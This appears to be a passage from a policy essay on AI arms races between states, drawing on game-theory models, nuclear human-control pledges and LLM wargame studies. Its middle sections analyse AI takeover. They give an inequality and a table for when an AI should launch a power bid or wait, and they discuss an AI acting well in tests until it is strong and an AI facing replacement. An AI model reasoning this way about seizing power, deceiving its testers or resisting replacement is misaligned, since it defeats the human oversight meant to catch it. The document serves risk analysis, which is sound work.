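| Accelerates | Normal pace | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 3 |
| Normal pace | Accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |

A country does better by accelerating alone than under joint restraint when *c* is 1, but not when *c* is 3, so restraint breaks down only in the first case. In both cases, a country does better to accelerate if its rival does, because it will face the danger anyway. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

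### Losing control of a superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They reason from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, without endorsing those assumptions. The table lists each step of their reasoning and what would defeat it.

| Premise | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The first state to build superintelligence could defeat any military, even a nuclear-armed one. | AI improves slowly enough for rivals to keep up, or nuclear forces survive anything it can do. |
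| Governments understand this and put their own survival first. | Leaders do not believe it, or they want dominance enough to gamble on it. |
| A superintelligence that could defeat any military would threaten its owner too if it escaped control. | Its power depends on weapons, factories or chips that its owner can withhold. |
| Only very fast progress would give such a lead, and fast progress makes control harder. | Methods that control weaker systems still work on much stronger ones, or AI speeds up safety research just as much. |
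| A race moves effort from control to capability. | Work on control also makes the AI more useful, so racing states do it anyway. |
| Each state would therefore rather that nobody built superintelligence than build it first in a race. | The risk of losing control is small and victory is worth a great deal. |

Advocates of a race cannot easily escape the argument against racing by denying that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Without that advantage, the United States has less reason to fear coming second. The argument is much weaker if the advantage would be large but not decisive, because a state might want it badly and also expect to survive losing control of the AI.

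An AI that could defeat other armies might still be unable to defeat its own state's. It might win a war by designing weapons that people then build and fire, in which case the state could stop cooperating with it. Katzke and Futerman reply that much of the military value of superintelligence would come from its ability to act on its own, whereas nuclear weapons need people to use them. This is plausible for a war fought at machine speed, and it implies that a state could make itself safer by giving the AI less authority, though this would make the AI somewhat less useful militarily.

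Katzke and Futerman's conclusion requires only that leaders want their own state to survive. Leaders need not care about humanity as a whole, as Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project did when he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman also identify two other dangers of racing: a rival might attack the project, and a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could give a few people unchecked power at home.

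How much trust the states need depends on the payoffs. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table reverses these last two payoffs, which doesn't fit a trust dilemma. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race.

In another example from the same paper, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards a Chinese superintelligence as equally fatal whether or not China controls it. A government that cares only about survival should then build one unless it puts the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent. Both examples are trust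 dilemmas, but two wary governments would struggle to stay out of this race, whereas they could easily avoid the first.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the prospect of a worse disaster does not deter a race. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, which is worth *V* and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. Deploying costs *I*, and the player who comes second gets a share *S* of the value.

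leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player faces the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, whether it leads or follows, so this loss doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But the expected payoff from deploying is positive only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

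Suppose the winner takes everything, the AI is 80 percent likely to be safe, *I* is 1 and *D* is 20. Players prefer leading to following when *V* is above 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 6.25. If *V* is 3, the leader expects −2.6 and the follower −4. Raising *D* to 100 leaves the lower threshold at 1.25 but raises the upper one to 26.25, so the suicide region grows as the disaster gets worse.

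The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, its rival deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster. If neither player deploys, there is no disaster. If that outcome counts as zero, a player who expects its rival to wait should also wait, because deploying would give it −2.6. With those payoffs the game is a trust dilemma, and the suicide region arises when the players don't trust each other to wait.

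Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way and that each side takes the other's acceleration as given. That may become true late in a race, when each government thinks the other is weeks from deploying, but it poorly describes a period when one side is not visibly racing to superintelligence. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could remove the pressure while a rival is far from being able to deploy, though he expects a sprint once the rival gets close.

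The model is more convincing for states that trust their own engineers more than their rival's. If a state thinks its AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 70 percent, it will see deploying first as a way to reduce the danger. With *D* at 20, the 10-point difference adds 2 to the value of leading, which is more than the cost of deployment. The state would then deploy an AI with no economic value rather than let its rival go first. Both governments could reason this way, and greater fear of a disaster would make them hurry more.

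For the same reason, Tan doubts that a serious but survivable AI accident would stop a race. Fatal accidents halted crewed flights during the Moon race, but one country's accidents did not endanger the other, so each could make itself safer by stopping. A state that stopped building AGI would still be exposed to its rival's mistakes.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let states pause as well as race, and calculate how bad a disaster has to be before pausing pays. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their variables are:

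- Δ, the leader's advantage in capability.
- *W*, the winner's advantage. At 0 losing safely is as good as winning, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *C*, the cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1. Unlike the 2013 model, this one lets a disaster be far worse than losing.
- σ, uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. It works as the reverse of decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10.
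- *s*, the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

In the paper's model, a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. This figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers varied widely. The model also makes the generous assumption that pausing removes all the danger, and a state that pauses can still win.

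Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ, the boost from racing. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

If its rival races, it should still pause when

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

These conditions produce four strategic worlds. The values in the table are for *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

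| World | Stable outcome | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, *C* below about 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | Equal states, *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, *C* above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader 88 percent likely to win, *C* from about 1.4 to 3.6 |

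A joint pause between equal states is stable if the step from losing the race to catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as the step from winning to losing. A government that fears extinction would easily meet this condition. The threshold for pausing while a rival races is more than five times as high.

In subversion, the least familiar of these worlds, a leader that pauses while the laggard races lowers its chance of winning from 88 percent to 62 percent. But a careful leader causes no disaster if it wins, so pausing also cuts the overall risk of disaster from 15 percent to about 6 percent. The leader accepts a lower chance of winning in return for the lower risk, and the laggard exploits this caution by racing.

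More uncertainty about the technology discourages racing. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9. Claims that superintelligence is certain to arrive, or that it will give the winner a decisive advantage, therefore push states towards a race even if nobody changes their mind about the danger.

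The model also explains why Tan seems to disagree with Katzke and Futerman. Fear of disaster makes a joint pause more stable, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but it does much less to restrain a state that expects its rival to race regardless. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a large enough *C* makes even that state pause, because pausing gives it a chance of winning safely. Nothing can persuade Tan's follower to wait, because it has no such chance.

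### What the models leave out

Safety work may make an AI more useful to an army. Commanders need systems that follow orders and hit the right targets, and a rushed project can lose time, as the Soviet N1 rocket program did. Abraham and colleagues accept that rushing could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls development, and that strategies might change if speed did not increase risk. In the 2013 model, every precaution lowers a team's score, so safety work cannot make a team's AI more useful.

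This objection is strong for faults that users can see, because armies have good reason to fix those even in a race. A state would therefore probably abandon less testing than the models predict. But an AI could obey in every test and exercise, and act against its owners only once it had enough power to succeed. Until then, commanders would see nothing wrong. A racing state is most likely to cut the search for this kind of fault, because it takes time and may not improve performance.

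Leaders also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk. Suppose *C* is really 5 for two equal states, but both governments believe it is 1. They will race, although a joint pause would be stable if they knew the truth. If only one government underestimates the danger, the result may be worse. If one believes that *C* is 10 and the other that it is 1, with *W* and σ as in the table, the more worried government pauses while the other races and wins 82 percent of the time.

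Roussel and colleagues think perceived risk is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that year at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are good evidence that experts became more worried and that governments noticed, but weaker evidence about what a president would do in a close race.

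The models treat each state as a single actor with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that parties compete for power within states, and that elections every four years can make short-term gains more attractive than the national interest. If Katzke and Futerman are right that superintelligence would give its controllers enormous power at home, the controllers might want to race even when their country would be better off pausing. A government may also be unable to make its companies hold back. With several competing labs in each country, the race would be more like one between five teams than one between two.

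Disagreement within a state can also protect safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. Teller's colleagues studied the problem and found the danger very unlikely before they tested the bomb. In a more secretive project, fewer people would know enough to ask for such a check.

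## Why rivalry may move power to AI systems early

Teller's colleagues had time to check whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. States in a close race may not want to take time for such checks, and may let AI systems make decisions that people used to make or review. AI systems might also try to gain power that nobody chose to give them. Either can happen without the other, since an army could give far too much authority to an obedient AI, and an AI with little authority could try to get more.

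### Handing over decisions to save time

Lem described how states might give up control in *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel that Turchin and Denkenberger quote. One of its characters imagines that the nuclear arms race has reached its limit and only the commanders' brains are left to improve. Human brains cannot be improved, so both superpowers build strategic computers. As in chess, a machine that looks ten moves ahead always beats one that looks eight or nine ahead, so neither side can safely stop enlarging its machine.

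A larger computer needs more data and starts to direct more of society. It might decide that the country needs more of a certain kind of steel and ask for a loan to produce it. The other side can take the lead while parliament debates the loan, so parliament eventually loses its say. Above all, each computer asks to be enlarged. The two machines end up using people to compete with each other, which the character expects to be even more destructive than nuclear war.

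In this story, people give the computers power one decision at a time, without any rebellion by the computers, and each decision makes sense given what the rival is doing. But Lem's character assumes that looking further ahead always wins and that debate only wastes time. War is less predictable than chess, and Turchin and Denkenberger point out that armies have won many wars by breaking the old rules. A parliament that delays a loan might also notice that the computer is wrong. Turchin and Denkenberger add that democracies have not been eager to replace their governments with an electronic brain.

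Lem's point about delay is harder to dismiss. If officers take two days to plan an operation, an hour of review takes up about 2 percent of the total time. If an AI produces the plan in five minutes, the same review takes up about 92 percent. The review is as useful as before, but skipping it now gives a commander a much larger relative gain in speed.

An army can also keep human review but lose most of its benefit if officers have too little time for each recommendation. If the number of recommendations an officer gets in an eight-hour shift rises from 30 to 960, the time available for each falls from 16 minutes to 30 seconds. MINT Research's literature review, *AI in War and by the Military*, cites a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that people swamped with data will simply keep clicking "accept".

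Armed forces already use AI for several kinds of work that Lem's computers did:

- **Planning and intelligence.** The Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks.
- **Targeting.** MINT Research's review mentions a 2024 paper by Kozlovski and Atay on Israel's reported use of AI targeting systems in Gaza.
- **Cyber operations.** Dubber and Lazar, also cited in the review, argue that AI can already help with every stage of a cyberattack. To build a system that runs whole attacks by itself, an army would mainly have to join existing tools together.
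- **Procurement.** The Pentagon is adopting AI for back-office work, which is a long way from letting a computer decide how much steel the country makes.

These cases are stronger evidence that armies want speed than that rivalry between AI powers makes them delegate to AI. Israel was not racing another advanced AI developer in Gaza, and commanders in any war want to find targets quickly. A race could still strengthen the desire for speed, because a state whose rival plans in minutes has more to lose by planning in days.

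Delegation is most dangerous when both sides do it. Turchin and Denkenberger compare a possible war between two military AIs to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden fall in the stock market. Two AIs might keep a stable balance for a long time, then escalate cyberattacks against each other within minutes or even milliseconds. Nobody has the power to halt two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone.

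### Human control of nuclear weapons

States' clearest promises to keep people in control concern nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made such a promise in some form. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) shows that the wording varies a good deal.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
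| United States (2026) | A human will stay "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia (2026) | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the highest leaders |
| China (2025) | People must take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons must be under human control |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Human political control of its nuclear weapons will continue at all times |
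| France (2022) | People will control and take part in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| India (2026) | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | It supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack a target until that person has selected and authorised it. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated attack but does not have to approve it. The nuclear states have not agreed on these definitions or on what AI may do in nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association found no active talks between the major nuclear states on enforcing the principle of human control. Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define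 the term.

Under a promise that covers only the final decision, an AI could still judge whether a warning of incoming missiles is real, choose which options to show the president, and estimate how each would turn out. The president would then decide on the basis of the AI's work. The American and French promises partly address this because they also cover informing the decision. The American law is narrower, since it requires "positive human actions" only in carrying out the president's decisions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that AI is speeding up nuclear decision-making while states still lack shared definitions of human control. The Arms Control Association calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

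New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that national leaders are very unlikely to hand the nuclear launch decision to a machine, which made it easy for Presidents Biden and Xi to promise in November 2024 to keep that decision under human control. This seems right for a leader who expects to survive long enough to decide, but one who fears dying in a surprise attack has a reason to automate retaliation. Rendall and colleagues treat the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They think automation might also appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and a race would produce such states.

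Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make more rational decisions than frightened people. But its abilities develop unevenly, so it might miss things people grasp intuitively, and an enemy might manipulate it. Officials who did not understand these weaknesses could rely on it too much in a crisis.

### Why an AI might seek power itself

An AI might also try to gain power even if no one offers it. The main argument for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate goals. An AI meant to cure diseases and an AI meant to win wars would both do better with more computing power and would fail if someone switched them off. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. Bostrom later listed five of these intermediate goals: preserving itself, protecting its values from change, becoming more intelligent, improving its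 technology, and gaining resources.

Turchin and Denkenberger propose that AI systems would also have a drive to militarise, which they define as creating a strategy for winning and instruments that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation. An AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, or have no limit in time, will come into conflict with others who want something different, which might include its makers, states, teams building other AIs, or those AIs themselves. A benevolent AI would face the same problem, because it could not protect people if a hostile AI defeated it.

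Competition would then favour AIs aimed at dominance. An AI with modest or mixed goals would have to act for a time as if winning were its only goal, or it would lose to an AI that had only that goal. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a faster takeoff to give military projects a further advantage.

They think a similar selection would operate among people. If nobody knows how to control a powerful AI, even a reckless person has a reason not to start one. A method of control would remove that reason, though most people might still hold back. The first to go ahead would tend to be unusually tolerant of risk and eager for power, and an AI that obeyed them would serve those aims. Better methods of control could therefore reduce the risk of a takeover by AI but raise the risk of one by people.

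Selection of this kind needs many competitors and a way for the aggressive ones to eliminate the rest. But only a few companies and states can build frontier AI, and most of the companies care more about winning customers than about gaining global control. The militarisation drive also depends on the AI having unlimited goals. An AI whose only goal is to finish a particular task has much less reason to fight. This is less reassuring in a race, because a government might want an AI with an open-ended goal, such as keeping the country ahead of its rival.

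Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that military aims distort an AI's values. An AI that is better at violence than at negotiation will tend to solve problems with violence. It could also prepare for war indefinitely, because there might always be another enemy, even a hypothetical one in space. They compare this with the Soviet Union, which put enormous resources into its military instead of the welfare of its workers.

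The Soviet comparison shows that a state can keep postponing its stated goals, but Soviet officials had budgets and careers to protect, and an AI may have nothing similar. Value drift also conflicts with Bostrom's list, in which an AI tries to protect its values from change. Postponement is more plausible than drift, because an AI could keep a benevolent goal intact and never judge itself secure enough to act on it. Before an AI was able to resist, its developers could also distort its values by training it mostly to win wars.

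### When an early bid would pay

An AI that wanted power might do best to behave well until it was much stronger. A race could make waiting less attractive. Let *a* be the chance that a bid for power would succeed now, and *b* the chance that it would succeed later, when the AI is more capable. Let *q* be the chance that the AI will still be in place by then, without a rival strong enough to stop it. An AI that cared only about success would do better to act now if

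*a* > *q* × *b*

This inequality is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, the AI should wait once *q* exceeds 0.2, even though an immediate bid has a 10 percent chance of working.

Rivals and rapid replacement both lower *q*. In the next table, the AI has an even chance of keeping its position each time its developers bring out a new model. For example, with two replacements and a 40 percent chance of a strong rival, *q* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.15.

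| Replacements while the AI waits | Chance of a strong rival | *q* | Chance that waiting succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.90 | 45% | Wait |
| One | 10% | 0.45 | 23% | Wait |
| Two | 10% | 0.23 | 11% | Wait |
| Two | 40% | 0.15 | 8% | Act now |
| Three | 10% | 0.11 | 6% | Act now |

Racing developers would probably replace their models more often, and in a close race a strong rival is likely to appear soon. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that, in the extreme case of 1,000 teams due to build AGI at random times within a year, the second would follow the first by around eight hours. They admit that most AI teams are not trying to build AGI, so the real gap would be much longer.

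Delegation could also give an AI more reason to act now. If an army gave the AI control of weapons or computer networks and this raised *a* from 0.1 to 0.2, the AI would do better to act now whenever *q* was below 0.4, rather than only when it was below 0.2. Its later chances might improve too, but an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon would gain little from them.

Replacement matters less to an AI that expects the next model to share its goals. It can leave the bid to its successor, which gives it a reason to ensure that the successor does share them. The inequality also applies only to an AI that plans far ahead and cares about what happens after its current task. An AI without such aims would gain nothing from a bid at any value of *q*.

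An early bid would also make more enemies, which is part of why Turchin and Denkenberger expect cooperative projects to win. If the extra opposition reduced *a* to 0.02, the AI should wait unless *q* was below 0.04. But this opposition is only a reason to delay, because the AI could still turn on its owners after they had won.

An AI might gain more by cooperating than by making a bid for power. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that trade between people and AI would create immense value in the long run, while violence would destroy it. If working with its owners reliably gave an AI more than a tenth of what it wanted, and a failed bid gave it nothing, a bid with a 10 percent chance of complete success would not be worth making. The argument weakens as the AI grows stronger. Turchin and Denkenberger quote Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in whose model rational agents trade only while they gain more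 from trade than from taking resources by force.

Weak early attempts may also warn people, since a failed one could lead developers to search for the same fault in their other systems. An AI that cared about later AIs with similar goals would therefore have another reason to wait. People would also be better off with several clumsy early attempts than one competent late one, as long as they responded. Tan's doubts about whether an accident would stop a race also apply here, because a government might hide the attempt, fix the particular fault and carry on, especially if it thought its rival was close.

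### Bargaining between people and AI

Two sides might fail to agree on terms even if cooperation would benefit both. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) examines this problem with a model that political scientists apply to wars between states. War harms both sides, so if they know their chances of winning, they can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if one cannot trust the other to keep its promises.

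Goldstein thinks both problems are especially likely between people and AGI. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or understand how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Each could therefore overestimate its own chances. AI could also become much more powerful very quickly, which would make it hard to trust an agreement made while it was weak.

A shift in power can cause a fight even when everyone knows the odds. In a simple example, people and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 point in each of two years. If they fight, each side loses 0.05 points and the winner keeps everything from then on. The AI has a 10 percent chance of winning a fight in the first year and a 50 percent chance in the second.

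People who fight this year can expect 2 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 1.75 points. If they wait, they can get at most 1 point this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 points by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves people with at most 0.55 points next year, and at most 1.55 in total. They do better to fight now, unless they can make the AI keep a promise to accept less next year.

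An AI that faces replacement has the same problem from the other side. Its power will soon fall, and it has no way to hold people to any promise to keep it running or respect its wishes. A race makes such a promise less believable, because a state that keeps an old model in service may fall behind. Here *q* is low because people cannot make a credible commitment.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs basic private law rights, which would make some bargains between people and AI enforceable, though they accept that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways. A government in a hurry might be reluctant to give its most valuable military systems rights that limited how it could use them. Courts would also need enough power over both the government and the AI to enforce their rulings.

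### How language models behave in simulated conflicts

In most experiments on how current language models act towards rivals, the model plays or advises a government. The results are therefore better evidence about the advice officials might get than about whether an AI would seek power for itself.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, first released in February 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dangerous situations. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to turn each suitable risk from a database of AI risks into a story with the structure of a simple game. In each game, two copies of the same model made one choice each, without communicating. The researchers counted a success when the two choices gave the best combined result.

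The models failed in 39 percent of cases. They reached the best result in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, 57 percent of stag hunts (trust dilemmas), and 77 percent of games of Chicken, in which two players head for disaster unless one gives way.

In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister had to choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, Opus reached the best joint result 98 percent of the time and Grok 2 percent. A state's choice of AI adviser could therefore greatly affect its decisions.

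In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting benefits the individual player, so a model that fails this test by recommending acceleration may be giving a self-interested government what it asked for. The stag hunt results are more worrying, because even a self-interested player can do best by cooperating in that game. GPT-5.2 reached the best result in only 31 percent of stag hunt games.

The models also responded strongly to how the researchers presented the problem. In prisoner's dilemmas stripped of their story and reduced to payoffs, models defected about 91 percent of the time on average. Adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommended an action to each player, raised the overall success rate by 31 percentage points. Contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, contracts increased the rate of mutual disaster from 6 to 38 percent, because models that expected the other side to give way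 often went straight ahead.

Real rivals deal with each other repeatedly, and earlier choices affect later ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) reports a wargame study in which language models ran several invented nations. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

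Newer models also escalated in Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival superpowers in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

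GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline, and in every game with one. An AI that looks cautious in unhurried tests could therefore behave differently under the time pressure of an arms race. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

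Models reached all-out nuclear war three times in Payne's games. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases were simulated accidents, in which Payne's rules replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that AI models chose to use nuclear weapons much less often. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied them by changing the country and some of the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In answers about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, but they chose a nuclear threat 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

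Payne's models competed to win a long crisis, while those in the later study, by Jensen and colleagues, each answered a single question about what a state should do. Neither study shows how often an AI would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Payne's study is more informative about what can happen when two AIs keep responding to each other, and the study by Jensen and colleagues is more informative about how much the answers vary.

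A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked the same question twice could get very different advice. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, but in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

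They had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show that the models are more dangerous than officials. An earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, which MINT Research also reviews, did compare language models with human experts. The two groups behaved similarly overall but differed on some important actions. Multiple-choice questions may also make models look less cooperative than they are. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of arms control questions, and all 14 answers that rejected them proposed conditional cooperation.

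Models can hide their plans as well as escalate. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which models could send each other messages, 28 percent of the messages that losing players sent near the end contained threats they could not carry out. When players built a silo, they announced it 14 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for tanks. They may have been concealing the silos or have forgotten to mention them. Bluffing is also a normal part of such games, so this is weak evidence that an AI would deceive the people it works for.

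A deployed military system would differ from all the models tested in these studies. It would have its own instructions, classified documents and software tools, and officers would usually review its advice. These differences could make it safer or more dangerous, and Jensen and colleagues say that each such system needs separate testing. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players acted as two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. Until the cause is known, it will be hard to predict whether a military version of the same model would escalate too.

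Armies might use wargames that include language models to plan real operations. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that they should not do this without a safety case, a documented argument for safety that outsiders can check. If a language model both plays a side and decides what happens next, its own assumptions can determine the result, and officials may treat that result as independent support for a decision. Matlin thinks that wargames are useful for finding faults in an AI adviser, but that passing one does not show the adviser is safe.

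Military reliance on AI also complicates agreements between rivals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two countries sign an arms control treaty while each relies on its own AI to help make military decisions. No existing method can verify that an advanced AI will not choose catastrophic escalation, so neither country could prove to the other that its AI would comply with the treaty in a crisis.

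## How rivals may respond to a state that pulls ahead

A state that expects its rival to become far stronger has to doubt whether any treaty between them will last. It might act before a takeoff begins, while it still can.

### The logic of preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A state has this motive even before it sees a takeoff if it believes that one is coming and will give its rival a decisive strategic advantage.

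Suppose a state that is behind in AI would lose 100 points if its rival came to dominate it, and it thinks there is a 50 percent chance of this. Its expected loss from waiting is 50 points. If it attacked the rival's AI programme, it would lose 20 points from damage and retaliation, and would have a 60 percent chance of removing the danger. Its expected loss from attacking is therefore 20 + (0.5 × 0.4 × 100), or 40 points, so it does better to attack. Each later row of the table changes one of these values.

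| Situation | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 50 | 40 | Attack |
| Domination is only 20 percent likely | 20 | 28 | Wait |
| The attack is only 20 percent likely to work | 50 | 60 | Wait |
| The attack costs 60 points | 50 | 80 | Wait |
| The state believes a promise that it will lose no more than 30 points | 15 | 26 | Wait |

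The rival has good reason to make such a promise, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was dominant. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say beforehand that would bind it afterwards. The United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build an AI without this rule. But it might not want to restrict itself so tightly, and China would need some way to check that the AI followed these rules.

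A faster takeoff makes a small lead more likely to become decisive, so a rival's response depends partly on how fast it expects takeoff to be. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI improves gradually as developers add resources, but may lose more by waiting if AI improves abruptly. A government that thinks it will have time to respond is therefore less likely to attack, whether or not it is right.

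Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself makes disaster likely, because competitors cut corners. Kreps is right that uncertainty encourages miscalculation, but racing states would probably become more secretive, so greater speed may not bring the openness her argument needs.

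Governments have considered preventive attacks before. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack. Japan did attack the United States in 1941, and Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation cites this as a case of strategic desperation leading a state into a disastrous war.

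### What a rival could do

Spying is the mildest response, and intelligence agencies do it readily. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Although spying doesn't delay the leader, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think stolen models could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. But China has fewer chips to run a stolen model on, and its spies might learn what American labs had built without being able to predict its effects.

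Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and make better use of it. A government with that plan would want to protect its sources inside American labs rather than disrupt them.

Cyber sabotage could damage a model during training, or the chips, power and cooling it depends on. Training runs are unpredictable, so developers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. Developers track a model's performance closely and can restore a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

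Under Gan's formula, a lab that lost 11 percent of its computing power at the start of an 18-month takeoff would need only about three more weeks to complete it. Sabotage might do more harm by destroying trust in AI models. Delaney points out that China could claim to have planted hidden code in American models, and the United States might then hesitate to use them for anything important.

Missile strikes on data centres could destroy far more. A lab that lost 90 percent of its computing power would need about 15 more months by the same formula. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would make cooling and later expansion difficult.

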